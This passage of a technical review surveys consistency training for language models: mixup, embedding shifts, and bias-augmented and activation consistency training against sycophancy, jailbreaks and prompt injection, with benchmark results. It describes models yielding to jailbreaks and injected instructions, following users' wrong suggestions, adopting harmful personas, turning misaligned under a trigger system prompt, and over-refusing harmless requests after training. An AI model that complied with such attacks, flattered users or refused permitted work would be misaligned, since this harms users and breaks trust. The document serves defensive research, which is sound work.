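| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Largest slope | 0.4 | 4 |

No function through these two endpoints can have a maximum slope below 0.4, because the output would then fall by less than 0.8 over the 2 units. Only the straight line has a maximum slope of exactly 0.4.

A penalty that compares only the endpoints gives a ratio of 0.8/2 = 0.4 in both columns, so it can't detect the jump. Mixup can, because at distance 0.5 its target is 0.7 and the jumping model gives 0.9. But mixup checks only the points sampled along the line during training, so the slope just off the line can still be steep.

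The target should stay constant between two paraphrases. If the right probability is 0.9 for both wordings, it is 0.9 for every blend of them, and the smallest possible maximum slope is zero. If the developer instead blends the model's own predictions, say 0.9 for one wording and 0.6 for the other, the targets run evenly from 0.9 to 0.6 and the disagreement remains. The developer therefore has to choose a shared target first, such as the correct answer or a saved answer to the clean wording.

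### Mixing texts

Interpolating tokens directly is meaningless, as *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, so text methods mix embeddings or hidden states, the vectors inside the network. This gives a vector for a blend of "three" and "four", but no reader can say what the right answer to it would be, so the target, a linear mix of the two original targets, is chosen for smoothness.

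Sentences of unequal length are also difficult to blend. Blending "The cat sleeps" with "My neighbour's cat is asleep" position by position mixes "cat" with "neighbour's", although the sentences have much the same meaning, and leaves the last two words of the longer sentence unpaired. Some earlier methods filled the empty positions with padding tokens, which Kim, Jeong and Cho consider hard to justify because it is unclear what a padding token means.

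Their own method, LINDA, learns to interpolate. It converts two sentences into vectors, stretches or shrinks both sets to a length between the originals, and blends them. For sentences of 5 and 3 tokens and α = 0.5, the blend has 4 vectors. A decoder then writes a sentence from the blend, so the new input is real text. They trained LINDA on a million sentence pairs from Wikipedia. It worked well for enlarging the training sets of text classifiers, but each new sentence's label is still a calculated blend that nobody has checked.

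*SFTMix* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends mixup to models that write whole responses. It trains a reference model to find which examples that model predicts confidently, then pairs each of these with one predicted less confidently. It blends the two responses' last-layer hidden states and next-token targets at each position, up to the length of the shorter response.

On MT-Bench, which grades conversations out of 10, Llama-3.1-8B scored 4.58 with SFTMix and 4.36 without it. Qwen-2.5-14B scored 6.52 with it and 6.19 without. These scores measure response quality, and SFTMix pairs unrelated requests, so the results provide no direct evidence about paraphrases.

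SFTMix is also a limited test of smoothness because it blends vectors after the last transformer layer. The blend passes only through the output layer, where the scores always change linearly between the endpoints, so SFTMix does not detect steep changes in the earlier layers. The probabilities still change nonlinearly because of the softmax. In the 0.9-to-0.1 example, linear scores give a probability of 0.75 a quarter of the way along, instead of the target 0.7, and the maximum slope is 0.55 instead of 0.4.

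### From shifted embeddings to real rewrites

Robustness to small shifts may not carry over to paraphrases, because a paraphrase can be far outside the region that training covered. If training smooths the model within 0.002 units of each sentence, a paraphrase 2 units away is at a thousand times that distance. Most paraphrases also change the number of tokens, which a shift does not.

Some theory supports a carry-over. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, prove an upper bound on the error of simplified transformers on inputs an attacker has altered. The bound falls as the embedding shifts used in training get larger. But the theory assumes inputs are continuous vectors, so it doesn't cover a change from one word to another.

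Even consistency gained from training on written prompts may not carry over to new tasks. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) trained four models on 48 datasets, each with several prompt templates, and tested them on 11 datasets from unfamiliar tasks. One of the training methods was Qiang and colleagues' Jensen–Shannon penalty, which gave both Llama models their most consistent outputs across templates on the training tasks. On the new tasks this advantage disappeared, and for Llama-3.2-1B the penalty produced the least consistent outputs of the methods that used several templates.

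A simpler change worked better for the small models. Putting only one template in each training batch raised the worst-template score of Llama-3.2-1B from 0.210 to 0.363 on ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap with the reference answer. Sadrieh and Štefánik didn't test embedding shifts, which are further from real prompts than templates are. A developer who uses embedding shifts should therefore measure consistency on written paraphrases from new tasks rather than rely on a falling penalty.

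### Evidence on reasoning

There is little evidence that these methods make reasoning more consistent. SMART and R3F were published before long reasoning traces became common, and LAP was tested on general requests. *The Art of Mixology* (2026) reports that mixup for text is still largely limited to classification. In generation, each prediction depends on the text before it, so blending two examples distorts every prediction that follows.

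*Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (2025) studies theoretically how much a shift in the query's embedding can change the result of a multi-step process. It assumes a Lipschitz condition and treats the trace as a hidden state that each step updates from the previous state and the query. Suppose each step multiplies the existing difference by at most A, and the shift in the query adds at most δ at each step. After 50 steps, the difference is at most about 10δ if A = 0.9, 50δ if A = 1, and 1,164δ if A = 1.1. A small change in A can therefore determine whether the bound levels off or keeps growing. Written traces are harder to bound because switching to a different token is a discontinuous change.

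Models that reason in continuous vectors avoid that jump. *Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows* (2026) adds increasing noise to the reasoning vectors of one such model before it writes a program. At the highest noise level, the share of programs that pass their tests fell only from 86.0% to 83.6%, while the share whose text matched exactly fell from 97.3% to 27.8%. The paper takes this as a sign of a locally smooth reasoning space. But agreement on whether a program passes fell to 88.8%, and most of the changes in the other 11% or so of comparisons don't show in the average pass rate.

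Smoothness under random noise is also weak evidence about how such models handle deliberately misleading wording. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tested eight models that reason in continuous vectors, using problems reworded to mislead them without changing the right answer. Its hypothesis was that continuous reasoning leaves more room for small but influential shifts. The experiments found both similarities and differences in robustness between these models and models that write out their steps.

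The closest use of mixup in reasoning blends the targets and leaves the inputs unchanged. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) takes the embeddings of two explanations for the same query and trains a model on points between them to stop it from copying particular explanations too closely. Since the query stays the same, the method doesn't train the model to reason similarly about two wordings of a query, and a point halfway between two valid explanations may not correspond to a valid one.

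## Training pairs made by adding irrelevant cues to a prompt

A user might ask what 2 + 2 is, with 5 as option A and 4 as option B, and begin with "I like answer A, but what do you think?" The question alone is the clean prompt, and the question with that sentence added is the wrapped prompt. The added sentence is longer than the question, so the two prompts are far apart by edit distance. A developer can still treat them as neighbours because the user's preference doesn't affect the sum.

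Treating an added cue as irrelevant means setting the distance between the original prompt x and the modified prompt y to zero. The Lipschitz condition then becomes |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K · 0, so the two outputs must be equal for any K. Because the output difference can't be divided by a distance of zero, the methods in this section are consistency training rather than Lipschitz penalties in the strict sense.

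If the prompts with "I like answer A" and "I like answer B" are both at distance zero from the clean prompt, they are also at distance zero from each other, as in a chain of paraphrases, and the model must answer both in the same way. One of those suggestions may be right, so the model has to ignore correct hints as well as wrong ones.

### Matching the response

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) comes from Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They wanted to stop models from reasoning their way to whatever answer a cue suggested, which the models usually did without mentioning the cue. The method has three steps:

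1. Give the model the clean prompt and save its response, including any reasoning trace.
2. Add a cue that favours a randomly chosen answer. The choice is sometimes correct, so the model doesn't learn to do the opposite of what the cue suggests.
3. Fine-tune the model to produce the saved response y when it receives the wrapped prompt.

The loss is ordinary cross-entropy:

BCT loss = −Σₜ ln p(yₜ | wrapped prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

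When the saved responses are random samples from the starting model, training on them is equivalent to applying a KL penalty. Suppose the starting model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on the clean prompt, and the current model gives it 0.6 on the wrapped one. The expected cross-entropy is 0.55 nats. Of this, 0.23 is the KL divergence between the two distributions, and the rest is the entropy of the starting model's answers, which training can't change.

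The starting model serves as a frozen reference, but the loss does not measure whether the trained model still answers the clean prompt as it used to. Chua and colleagues therefore used ordinary instructions for half of the training data, with the model's own responses as targets.

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* tests bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) on GPT-3.5 Turbo, using prompts in which the user suggests an answer for training and different sets of questions for testing. Before training, a suggestion made the model choose a given wrong answer 23 percentage points more often. BCT reduced this effect to 3 points. Training the model instead on its own responses to clean prompts reduced it to 16 points, so 7 points of BCT's 20-point improvement did not depend on the pairs.

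### Matching the activations

Activation consistency training (ACT) compares the vectors inside the model instead of its responses. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* after an experiment with activation patching. They recorded the activations of Gemma 2 2B on a clean prompt, then overwrote its activations on the wrapped prompt with the recorded ones. Without patching, the untrained model avoided sycophancy (agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion) 49% of the time. Patching every layer at every prompt token raised this to 86%, while patching a single middle layer raised it to 65%.

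Patching requires the clean prompt, which a deployed model doesn't have. ACT instead trains the weights to produce the clean activations from the wrapped prompt:

ACT loss = average over layers and shared final tokens of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

Here h is the current model's activation vector at a given layer and token, and h₀ is the starting model's. For each pair, training goes through these steps:

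1. Run the starting model on the clean prompt and store its activations as constants.
2. Compare the two prompts backwards from the end until the tokens differ. Everything after that point is shared.
3. Run the current model on the wrapped prompt, compute the squared distance at each shared token and layer, and update the weights to reduce the average.

For example, with one shared token and two layers, the stored vectors might be (1, 2) and (0, 3) and the current ones (1, 4) and (1, 3). The squared distances are 4 and 1, so the loss is 2.5.

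Irpan and colleagues restricted the loss to the shared ending because training on all positions made the model's behaviour diverge. The length of this ending depends on where the cue is. It includes the whole question if the cue comes first, but only the tokens that mark the end of the user's turn if the cue comes last.

ACT raised Gemma 2 2B's rate of avoiding sycophancy from 49% to 64%, well short of the 86% achieved with patching. Patching covers the whole prompt and eliminates the difference in activations, while ACT covers only the end of the prompt and only reduces the difference.

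### Results on Gemma and Gemini

BCT and ACT performed about equally well on prompts with suggested answers. Across four Gemma models, BCT raised the rate of avoiding sycophancy by 10 to 13 percentage points and ACT raised it by 11 to 15. Gemini 2.5 Flash avoided sycophancy 86.0% of the time before training, 89.2% after BCT and 86.7% after ACT.

The targets need to come from the model itself. When Irpan and colleagues trained Flash on old responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. With BCT, which trains on the model's own responses, accuracy was 89.1%.

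The methods differed much more on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Irpan and colleagues kept only training pairs in which the model refused the clean request but complied with the same request wrapped in a jailbreak. The table shows the results for Flash. The last two columns give the share of harmless requests the model answered in two sets of requests chosen because they look harmful.

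| Training | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildguardTest | Answered, XSTest | Answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

Averaged over each pair of benchmarks, the attack success rate after BCT was 5.7%, and the model answered 75.5% of the harmless requests. After ACT, the figures were 38.1% and 88.3%. Using both methods at once gave almost the same result as BCT alone.

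The methods also changed the model differently. When Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses on Gemma 3 4B, BCT increased the distance between clean and wrapped activations, while ACT barely reduced the cross-entropy of the clean responses. Activation distance is therefore a poor measure of answer consistency, because a model's answers can become more consistent while its activations move further apart.

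### With reasoning switched on

Irpan and colleagues ran all their Flash experiments with thinking turned off, so their results provide little evidence about models that write a trace first. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) tested both BCT and ACT on five open reasoning models. BCT trained the model to reproduce a whole trace and response for each prompt. ACT covered only about six tokens, the formatting markers just before the trace, because these were the only ending that the clean and wrapped requests shared.

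They also added a term for harmless prompts:

total loss = loss on wrapped prompts + λ · loss on harmless prompts

The second term uses the same clean prompt for both members of the pair, so it penalises the model for moving away from its old behaviour on ordinary requests. The basic BCT and ACT losses have no such penalty.

ACT held the success rate of a fixed set of jailbreaks to 4% or less on four of the five models. With BCT, the rate was zero on two models and somewhat higher on the other three. Shah and colleagues then trained a separate attacker against each defended model. These attackers succeeded almost every time on undefended models. ACT reduced their success rate to nearly zero on three models, and BCT was much less reliable.

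Results were more mixed for prompt injection, in which text that the model is processing contains instructions from an attacker. On GPT-OSS-20B, attacks from one fixed benchmark succeeded 4.4% of the time with BCT and 29.6% with ACT. ACT did better against the trained attacker, which succeeded 37.0% of the time, compared with 57.4% for BCT. Neither method was robust on Gemma-4-E4B. On Phi-4-reasoning, BCT was more robust than ACT but lost accuracy on clean tasks.

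One experiment suggests why ACT did better against jailbreaks here than on Flash. Shah and colleagues replaced each defended model's trace with one in which the undefended model had decided to comply. The BCT models often complied too, while the ACT models still refused. BCT seems to have tied refusal to a particular kind of reasoning, whereas ACT influenced the decision before the reasoning began. ACT's effect is useful for safety, but it also means a model's final answer can contradict its trace. These tests scored only final behaviour, so they don't show whether the reasoning became more consistent.

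### Attention and MLP targets

A transformer layer has two main parts, attention and a small feed-forward network called an MLP. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, built a consistency loss for each:

- MLP consistency training (MLPCT) penalises the cosine distance between the MLP's hidden activations on the clean and wrapped prompts. The MLP weights stay frozen, so training can change only what attention passes to them.
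- Attention consistency training (AttCT) penalises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the attention weights on the two prompts. Attention weights add up to 1, so they can be compared like probabilities.

Both losses cover the tokens the prompts share. The table compares them with BCT and ACT on three problems. The first column shows how strongly a suggested wrong answer affected MMLU answers, averaged over five models. The second shows how often a model took on the persona of a harmful figure described in the prompt. The third shows how often a judge model found strongly distressed language in the twentieth response of conversations in which the user rejected every answer.

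| Training | Effect of a suggested answer (untrained = 1) | Harmful persona adopted | Distressed language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 93% | 62% |
| BCT | 0.95 | 0% | 0% |
| ACT | 0.03 | 39% | 90% |
| MLPCT | 0.10 | 0% | 89% |
| AttCT | 0.09 | 49% | 85% |

AttCT did best on a second test of suggested answers, where it left 2% of the original effect, and on jailbreaks, where it cut average success on ClearHarm from 35% to 27%. But on Qwen3-4B, which had initially refused nearly everything, it raised attack success from 6% to 27%.

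All three internal methods made the distressed language more common. Gautam and colleagues attribute this to most tokens in the wrapped prompt having no counterpart in the clean one. The clean prompt contains only the question, while the wrapped prompt contains up to 20 rounds of rejected answers. BCT avoids the problem because its target is a calm response.

The internal methods also fail when the misleading text comes after the prompt. Tokens cannot attend to later ones, so the clean and wrapped activations on the prompt are identical, and the loss is zero before training starts. In both models tested, BCT eliminated the extra compliance that such text caused. ACT raised it from 36% to 80% in Gemma-3-27B.

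A low learning rate may explain BCT's poor score on suggested answers, which is hard to reconcile with the large effects that Chua and colleagues and Irpan and colleagues found. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) reused the code from this study and found that BCT worked best at learning rates 10 to 100 times those in the study's settings. In the persona test, where Gautam and colleagues used a much higher rate, BCT succeeded completely. The table is therefore better evidence of where the internal methods fail than of BCT's weakness on suggested answers.

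Gautam and colleagues confirmed that BCT changes a model differently from the three methods that train on internal losses. Training on any one of the internal losses also lowered the other two, and all three methods shifted the activations in similar directions. BCT shifted them in an unrelated direction in the middle layers and in a partly opposite direction in later layers.

### From one kind of cue to another

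A developer can't list every misleading cue in advance, so it matters whether training on one protects against others. Chua and colleagues tested eight kinds of cue that were absent from training. Before BCT, these cues made GPT-3.5 Turbo choose the wrong answer 43 percentage points more often on average. BCT on suggested answers reduced that increase to 27 points, and the control reduced it to 38.

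The reduction varied widely around the average. The effect of a mislabelled example in the prompt fell from 36 points to 10, but that of a written argument for the wrong answer fell only from 67 to 59. Changing the order of two options had almost the same effect as before (51 and 49), perhaps because there is no added text to ignore. Training with many wordings of the suggestion left 63% of the effect of the other cues, compared with 80% for a single wording.

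None of this carried over to paraphrases. Chua and colleagues wrote ten versions of each question and measured the entropy of the model's answers, which is zero if all ten agree. It was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 after, the same as for the control. Learning to ignore a user's suggestion evidently doesn't teach a model to answer reworded questions consistently, so a developer who wants both needs to train on paraphrase pairs as well.

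Gautam and colleagues studied transfer between less closely related problems in Gemma-3-27B. The last column shows how much misleading text after the prompt increased compliance, measured on a different set of requests from the earlier test.

| Trained on | Effect of a suggested answer (untrained = 1) | Distress score, 0 to 10 | Extra compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 4.50 | 52% |
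| Suggested answers (MLPCT) | 0.04 | 5.91 | 34% |
| Jailbreaks (BCT) | 0.42 | 0.81 | 34% |
| Rejected answers (BCT) | 0.94 | 0.54 | 40% |

Training on jailbreaks more than halved the effect of suggested answers but didn't lower the success rate of jailbreaks themselves, which went from 49% to 51%. The improvements on other measures therefore can't come from learning to resist jailbreaks. Some of the improvement may come from fine-tuning in general, since training on ordinary instructions also lowered the distress score, to 3.20.

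The effect of the rejected-answer training on jailbreaks is unclear because the paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent. The main text reports that attack success rose from 49% to 87%, but the appendix gives the same figures for the refusal rate, and such a rise in refusals would be a large improvement.

Training transferred best between versions of the same cue. Gautam and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful advice about extreme sports, with a system prompt describing the harmful trait. Without that prompt, the models behaved almost normally, but with it, 29% to 40% of their responses to unrelated questions were misaligned. BCT on fewer than 200 pairs reduced that rate to close to zero, and to 3% or less for paraphrased or indirect versions of the prompt.

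Training with a cue in one position can fail to protect a model when the cue moves. Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B separately with BCT, ACT, AttCT and the reinforcement learning method RMCT, always placing the suggestion before the question. The models then followed wrong suggestions in that position much less often. When the suggestion came at the end, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of its effect, and BCT made Llama follow it more often than before training. Placing the training cues at several positions made BCT work against suggestions at the end too, but on Llama it halved the improvement for suggestions at the start.

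### Does the model learn to ignore too much?

Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to ignore irrelevant information might begin to ignore relevant information too. Still, the training seems to preserve general ability. After training on suggested answers, BCT and ACT changed MMLU accuracy by less than three points on every model. Chua and colleagues found no loss on MT-Bench, which grades conversations (8.41 after BCT, 8.35 before). In the reasoning models, jailbreak training with either method lowered MMLU accuracy by at most a few points.

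Jailbreak training with BCT may have lowered Flash's MMLU score. The model scored 85.4% after this training, while the untrained model scored 90.3% in the sycophancy experiments, a drop of about five points if the two tests are comparable.

A clearer drawback is that BCT made Flash refuse more harmless requests. The average share it answered fell from 93.8% to 75.5%. The training data probably explain much of this drop, because every target in the jailbreak set was a refusal and a model that refused everything would have fitted the set well.

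This increase in refusals of harmless requests doesn't seem inevitable. On Gemma 3 27B, BCT cut attack success on ClearHarm from 76.4% to 11.0%, while the average share of harmless requests answered fell only from 95.1% to 91.2%. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would solve the problem, but they left them out to compare the methods in isolation. The two test sets are small, with 191 requests in total, and deliberately include borderline cases, so the refusal rate for ordinary users would be much lower.

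But neither MMLU nor refusal rates can show whether a model ignores useful hints, because MMLU questions contain no hints. Chua and colleagues found early evidence of this problem on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistakes, where accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. In the persona test, the training examples all described Hitler, but BCT also stopped the model from adopting harmless personas, which it had previously done 97% of the time.

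Gupta and colleagues tested the objection by taking questions that a model got wrong without help and adding a suggestion of either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of suggestion more than half the time. Afterwards they followed both far less, and the drop was about the same for each. With all cue positions pooled, the drop for correct suggestions was 1.1 to 1.4 times the drop for wrong ones, except for BCT on Llama, where the ratio was 3.6 because the drop for wrong suggestions was so small.

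With a distance of zero, the loss is lowest when the user's suggestion has no effect on the model's answer. Ignoring the suggestion makes the model less accurate when users know something it doesn't. For example, a model split evenly between two options is right half the time if it ignores the user, but 80% of the time if it follows a user who is right 80% of the time.

In one variant of BCT, Gupta and colleagues used the correct answers to fix or discard bad targets, so that training rewarded the model for following correct suggestions. Correct suggestions still lost influence along with wrong ones, and the overall effect was weaker.

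These were small models that answered with a single letter. A model that reasons first has more opportunity to check a suggestion. But Gupta and colleagues cite a study by Tang and Khanna in which two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, trained on targets equivalent to BCT's, also became less likely to agree with a user who was right. So the objection holds for hints, even though the models keep most of their general ability. Before using such a method, a developer should test it with both correct and wrong suggestions, and with the cue in positions that training didn't cover.

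## Measuring the distance between two reasoning traces

A consistency loss needs a measure of how much the output has changed, which is hard to define for reasoning traces. Two correct traces for the same question usually differ in length and wording. The model also samples its tokens at random, so it can write different traces for the same prompt.

### Divergence from rounding alone

Greedy decoding removes the randomness by always choosing the most probable token, but the same prompt often still leads to different traces. Computers round the result of each addition, so a sum depends on the order in which the numbers are added, which varies with the hardware. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models on 12 hardware configurations that differed in the type and number of processors and in how many prompts they handled at once. With BF16, a common 16-bit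 number format, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote diverging traces for more than 90% of the problems in MATH500. With 32-bit numbers, this happened for 2.2%.

In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65% in another. The total variation distance between the two next-token distributions was only about 0.03, but greedy decoding picked different words, so every later token followed a different text.

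On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the length of this model's traces had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens across configurations. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, or nearly three problems. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write long traces, the figures were 211 tokens and 1.7 points. Part of the difference in length comes from the experiment's token limits, which were 32,768 for reasoning models and 2,048 for the others.

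Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format, on the same hardware. TinyLlama-1.1B wrote identical text with both formats for 41% of the GSM8K problems and gave the same final answer for 58%. It solved only about 2% of these problems in a related test, so most of the matching answers were probably wrong. The gap between the scores of the top two tokens predicted which outputs would diverge, but the size of the rounding error inside the network didn't. The median gap was about 0.00001 where outputs diverged and 5.9 in matched cases where they didn't.

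When the top two tokens have nearly equal scores, an arbitrarily small change in those scores can change all the text that follows, so a greedy trace has no finite local Lipschitz constant there. The probabilities still change smoothly, so a penalty should compare the distributions of traces that two prompts produce rather than one trace from each.

### Four distances

| What the developer compares | Method | What it can miss |
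|---|---|---|
| Next-token distributions on a fixed text | Run the model on one saved trace after each prompt | Changes that appear only in traces unlike the saved one |
| Aligned steps or segments | Split both traces and match the parts | Changes of meaning that the matching measure doesn't detect |
| Final answers | Sample traces and keep only the answers | Faulty reasoning that leads to the right answer |
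| Rates of a behaviour | Count how many sampled traces show it | Everything except that behaviour |

Using a fixed text avoids unequal lengths because both runs cover the same tokens. *LenGuard-GPC* (2026), a reinforcement learning method for spatial reasoning, samples responses only from a standard prompt. It then measures how far the token probabilities of those responses shift under a second, "guided" prompt and includes the result in the reward. BCT also trains on a fixed text, the saved response to the clean prompt.

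Comparing one sampled answer from each wording mixes the effect of wording with chance. Suppose a model answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, whatever the wording. The total variation distance between the answer distributions is zero, yet two sampled answers disagree 42% of the time. If the split were 90 to 10, they would disagree 18% of the time. Rewarding agreement between samples therefore trains the model to put more probability on one answer, even when wording has no effect.

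Measuring rates takes many samples. If a behaviour occurs in half of all traces, the difference between two rates based on 16 traces each has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. Reducing the standard error to 5 points takes 200 traces per prompt. The reinforcement learning method RMCT uses such rates in its reward.

### Adding up KL over a trace

The chain rule for KL divergence connects the fixed-text comparison to the distance between whole traces. Let P be the distribution of traces after prompt x, and Q the distribution after prompt x′. Then:

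KL(P‖Q) = average over traces y from P of Σₜ KL( P(next token | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ Q(next token | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

The developer samples a trace after x, computes the KL divergence at each token, and adds up the results. The average of this sum over many traces approximates the KL divergence between the two distributions of traces.

Small differences per token add up quickly. Changing the odds of two tokens from 50–50 to about 52–48 gives a KL divergence of roughly 0.001 nats. An average of 0.001 nats per token comes to 5 nats over 5,000 tokens. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation to √(5/2), or about 1.58, which provides no information because total variation can't exceed 1. The bound becomes informative only below 2 nats, or 0.0004 nats per token. Guaranteeing a total variation of at most 0.1 with this bound would require an average of at most 0.000004 nats per token.

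The inequality only partly explains this. If the trace consisted of 5,000 independent choices, each with its odds shifted in this way, the true total variation would be about 0.89. Someone who counted how often each option was chosen could usually tell which prompt had produced the trace. But the choices might be as minor as whether to write "so" or "thus", and have no effect on the answer.

Now suppose that 4,999 tokens are unaffected, but at the remaining one the probability of "add" falls from 0.99 to 0.01 and that of "subtract" rises from 0.01 to 0.99. That token contributes 4.5 nats, or 0.0009 nats per token when averaged over the trace. A penalty on average KL is therefore slightly smaller for this reversal than for the 5,000 harmless shifts, although the reversal probably changes the answer.

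### From traces to answers

The final answer is part of the trace, so if two distributions over traces are similar, the resulting distributions over answers are similar too. By the data-processing inequality, if the total variation distance between the trace distributions is 0.1, no answer's probability can differ by more than 0.1.

The reverse doesn't hold. Take the problem about two cyclists who ride towards each other from cities 45 miles apart. A model might add the speeds for one wording and, for another, work in half-hour steps that each bring the cyclists 15 miles closer. Both methods give 27 miles from the first city, so the total variation distance between the answers is 0, while the distance between the traces is 1.

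Du and colleagues found a similar pattern in computer programs. When Qwen2.5-3B was switched to a different number format, its programs had the same test outcome for 97.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, but only 26.2% of the outputs had identical text. Penalising every difference between traces would therefore discourage a model from using more than one valid method. Comparing only the answers avoids this but provides no direct pressure to correct faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

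### Two theories of how differences grow

In *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, presented at ICLR 2026, each step multiplies the difference between the two traces at the previous step by at most γ and adds at most C times the shift in the prompt. The paper assumes that γ is below 1, so the difference never exceeds C/(1 − γ) times the shift, however long the trace. With γ = 0.5 and C = 1, the bound is 1 times the shift after one step, 1.5 times after two and 1.75 times after three, and it approaches 2 times as the number of steps grows.

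The paper's formula doesn't establish either part of its conclusion that more steps reduce the effect of a changed prompt but can't eliminate it. The bound falls with length only if the difference after the first step is above the long-run limit, which is 2 in this example. But the first step starts from the same state for both prompts, so the paper's assumptions keep that difference at or below C, which is 1. The bound therefore rises with length. A positive upper bound also doesn't prove that any effect remains. The theory does show that each step shrinks the differences carried over from the previous step, and that the total difference stays bounded even though the changed prompt keeps adding new ones.

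In *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compare a model with the truth on a single prompt. They treat a trace as a series of questions and answers. To calculate 7 × 26, for example, the model works out 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. An error in one answer changes the questions that depend on it.

In their theory, φ limits how much an answer changes when its question changes, and δ limits how much a new question changes when the earlier questions and answers change. If φ is at least 1 or δ is at most 1, the growth factor for K questions is:

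1 + φδ + (φδ)² + … + (φδ)ᴷ⁻²

For 11 questions, the factor is about 2 when φδ = 0.5, 10 when φδ = 1, and 1,023 when φδ = 2. The accumulated error is at most proportional to this factor times the model's largest error on any single question. Zhang and colleagues construct cases that reach this bound exactly, so tightening it would require further assumptions.

The product φδ can be misleading when φ is below 1 and δ is above 1. With φ = 0.5 and δ = 1.5, the product is 0.75, and the series would never exceed 4. The actual factor for 11 questions is 45, and it grows by half with each further question. The factor keeps growing because a new question can depend directly on an earlier question, bypassing the answers that would have shrunk the error.

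The two papers are compatible. *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* rules out runaway growth by assuming γ < 1, while Zhang and colleagues allow any finite slope. The first paper measures the effect of changing the prompt, and the second measures the effect of the model's own mistakes. Both leave out random sampling.

Both bounds also require finite slopes, which written traces lack wherever greedy decoding can switch tokens. Zhang and colleagues prove that if even one part of the process lacks a finite slope, the accumulated error can be as large as the loss allows, even when the model is almost exactly right on each individual question. This result may be more relevant to written traces than the two bounds are.

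### Does reasoning make answers more consistent?

In a July 2026 study of 13 models, Faghih and colleagues ran six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, with and without long reasoning. They measured the mismatch rate, the share of questions on which the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across paraphrases. Averaged over four benchmarks, larger models were more accurate and more consistent, and so were models using long reasoning. Considerable inconsistency remained even with reasoning.

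The study's main results give mismatch rates for each of the six sizes:

| Parameters | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 9.1% | 21.9% | 17.7% | 23.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 21.8% | 23.1% | 11.4% | 11.9% |
| 4 billion | 20.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% | 7.3% |
| 8 billion | 16.3% | 15.7% | 4.8% | 8.4% |
| 14 billion | 16.3% | 11.7% | 3.3% | 5.6% |
| 32 billion | 15.0% | 13.7% | 4.1% | 6.2% |

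The improvement is clearest in mathematics and levels off among the largest models. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, the smallest model had the lowest mismatch rate but got almost none of the questions right.

*Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* also measures the entropy of a model's answers across many prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. On MATH, the entropy was 0.475 for Llama 2 7B, which got 14% of the problems right, and 0.097 for Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, which got 77% right. The models differ in far more than trace length.

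Neither experiment separates lower sensitivity from higher accuracy. A model that is nearly always right will rarely change its answer, whatever made it accurate. Faghih and colleagues also used greedy decoding, so when two tokens were nearly tied, a new wording could flip the answer while barely changing the probabilities. They compared only the final grades, so their results don't show whether the traces became more alike.

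### Aligning segments

A penalty can give more weight to the part of an output that changed most. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, do this with a method called S²R², which works as follows:

1. Split each output into segments at punctuation marks.
2. Average the model's internal vectors within each segment.
3. Compute the cosine distance between every segment of one output and every segment of the other.
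4. Find the matching with the lowest total distance. This is an optimal transport problem, in which one segment can match parts of several others, so the outputs can have different numbers of segments.
5. Add the average distance to a smooth approximation of the largest one.

Suppose an output has ten segments, and either one drifts by 0.8 while the rest stay the same, or all ten drift by 0.08. The average is 0.08 in both cases, but the approximate maximum is 0.80 in the first and 0.31 in the second (with the sharpness parameter β set to 10). The penalty is more than twice as large when the drift is concentrated in one segment. S²R² also penalises the size of the changes that fine-tuning makes to the attention weights. The loss does not divide by the distance between the inputs.

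During training, the model processes the same reference text after the clean and the altered input instead of generating its own output for each, so the segments contain the same words both times. This makes them much easier to match than segments from two freely generated traces.
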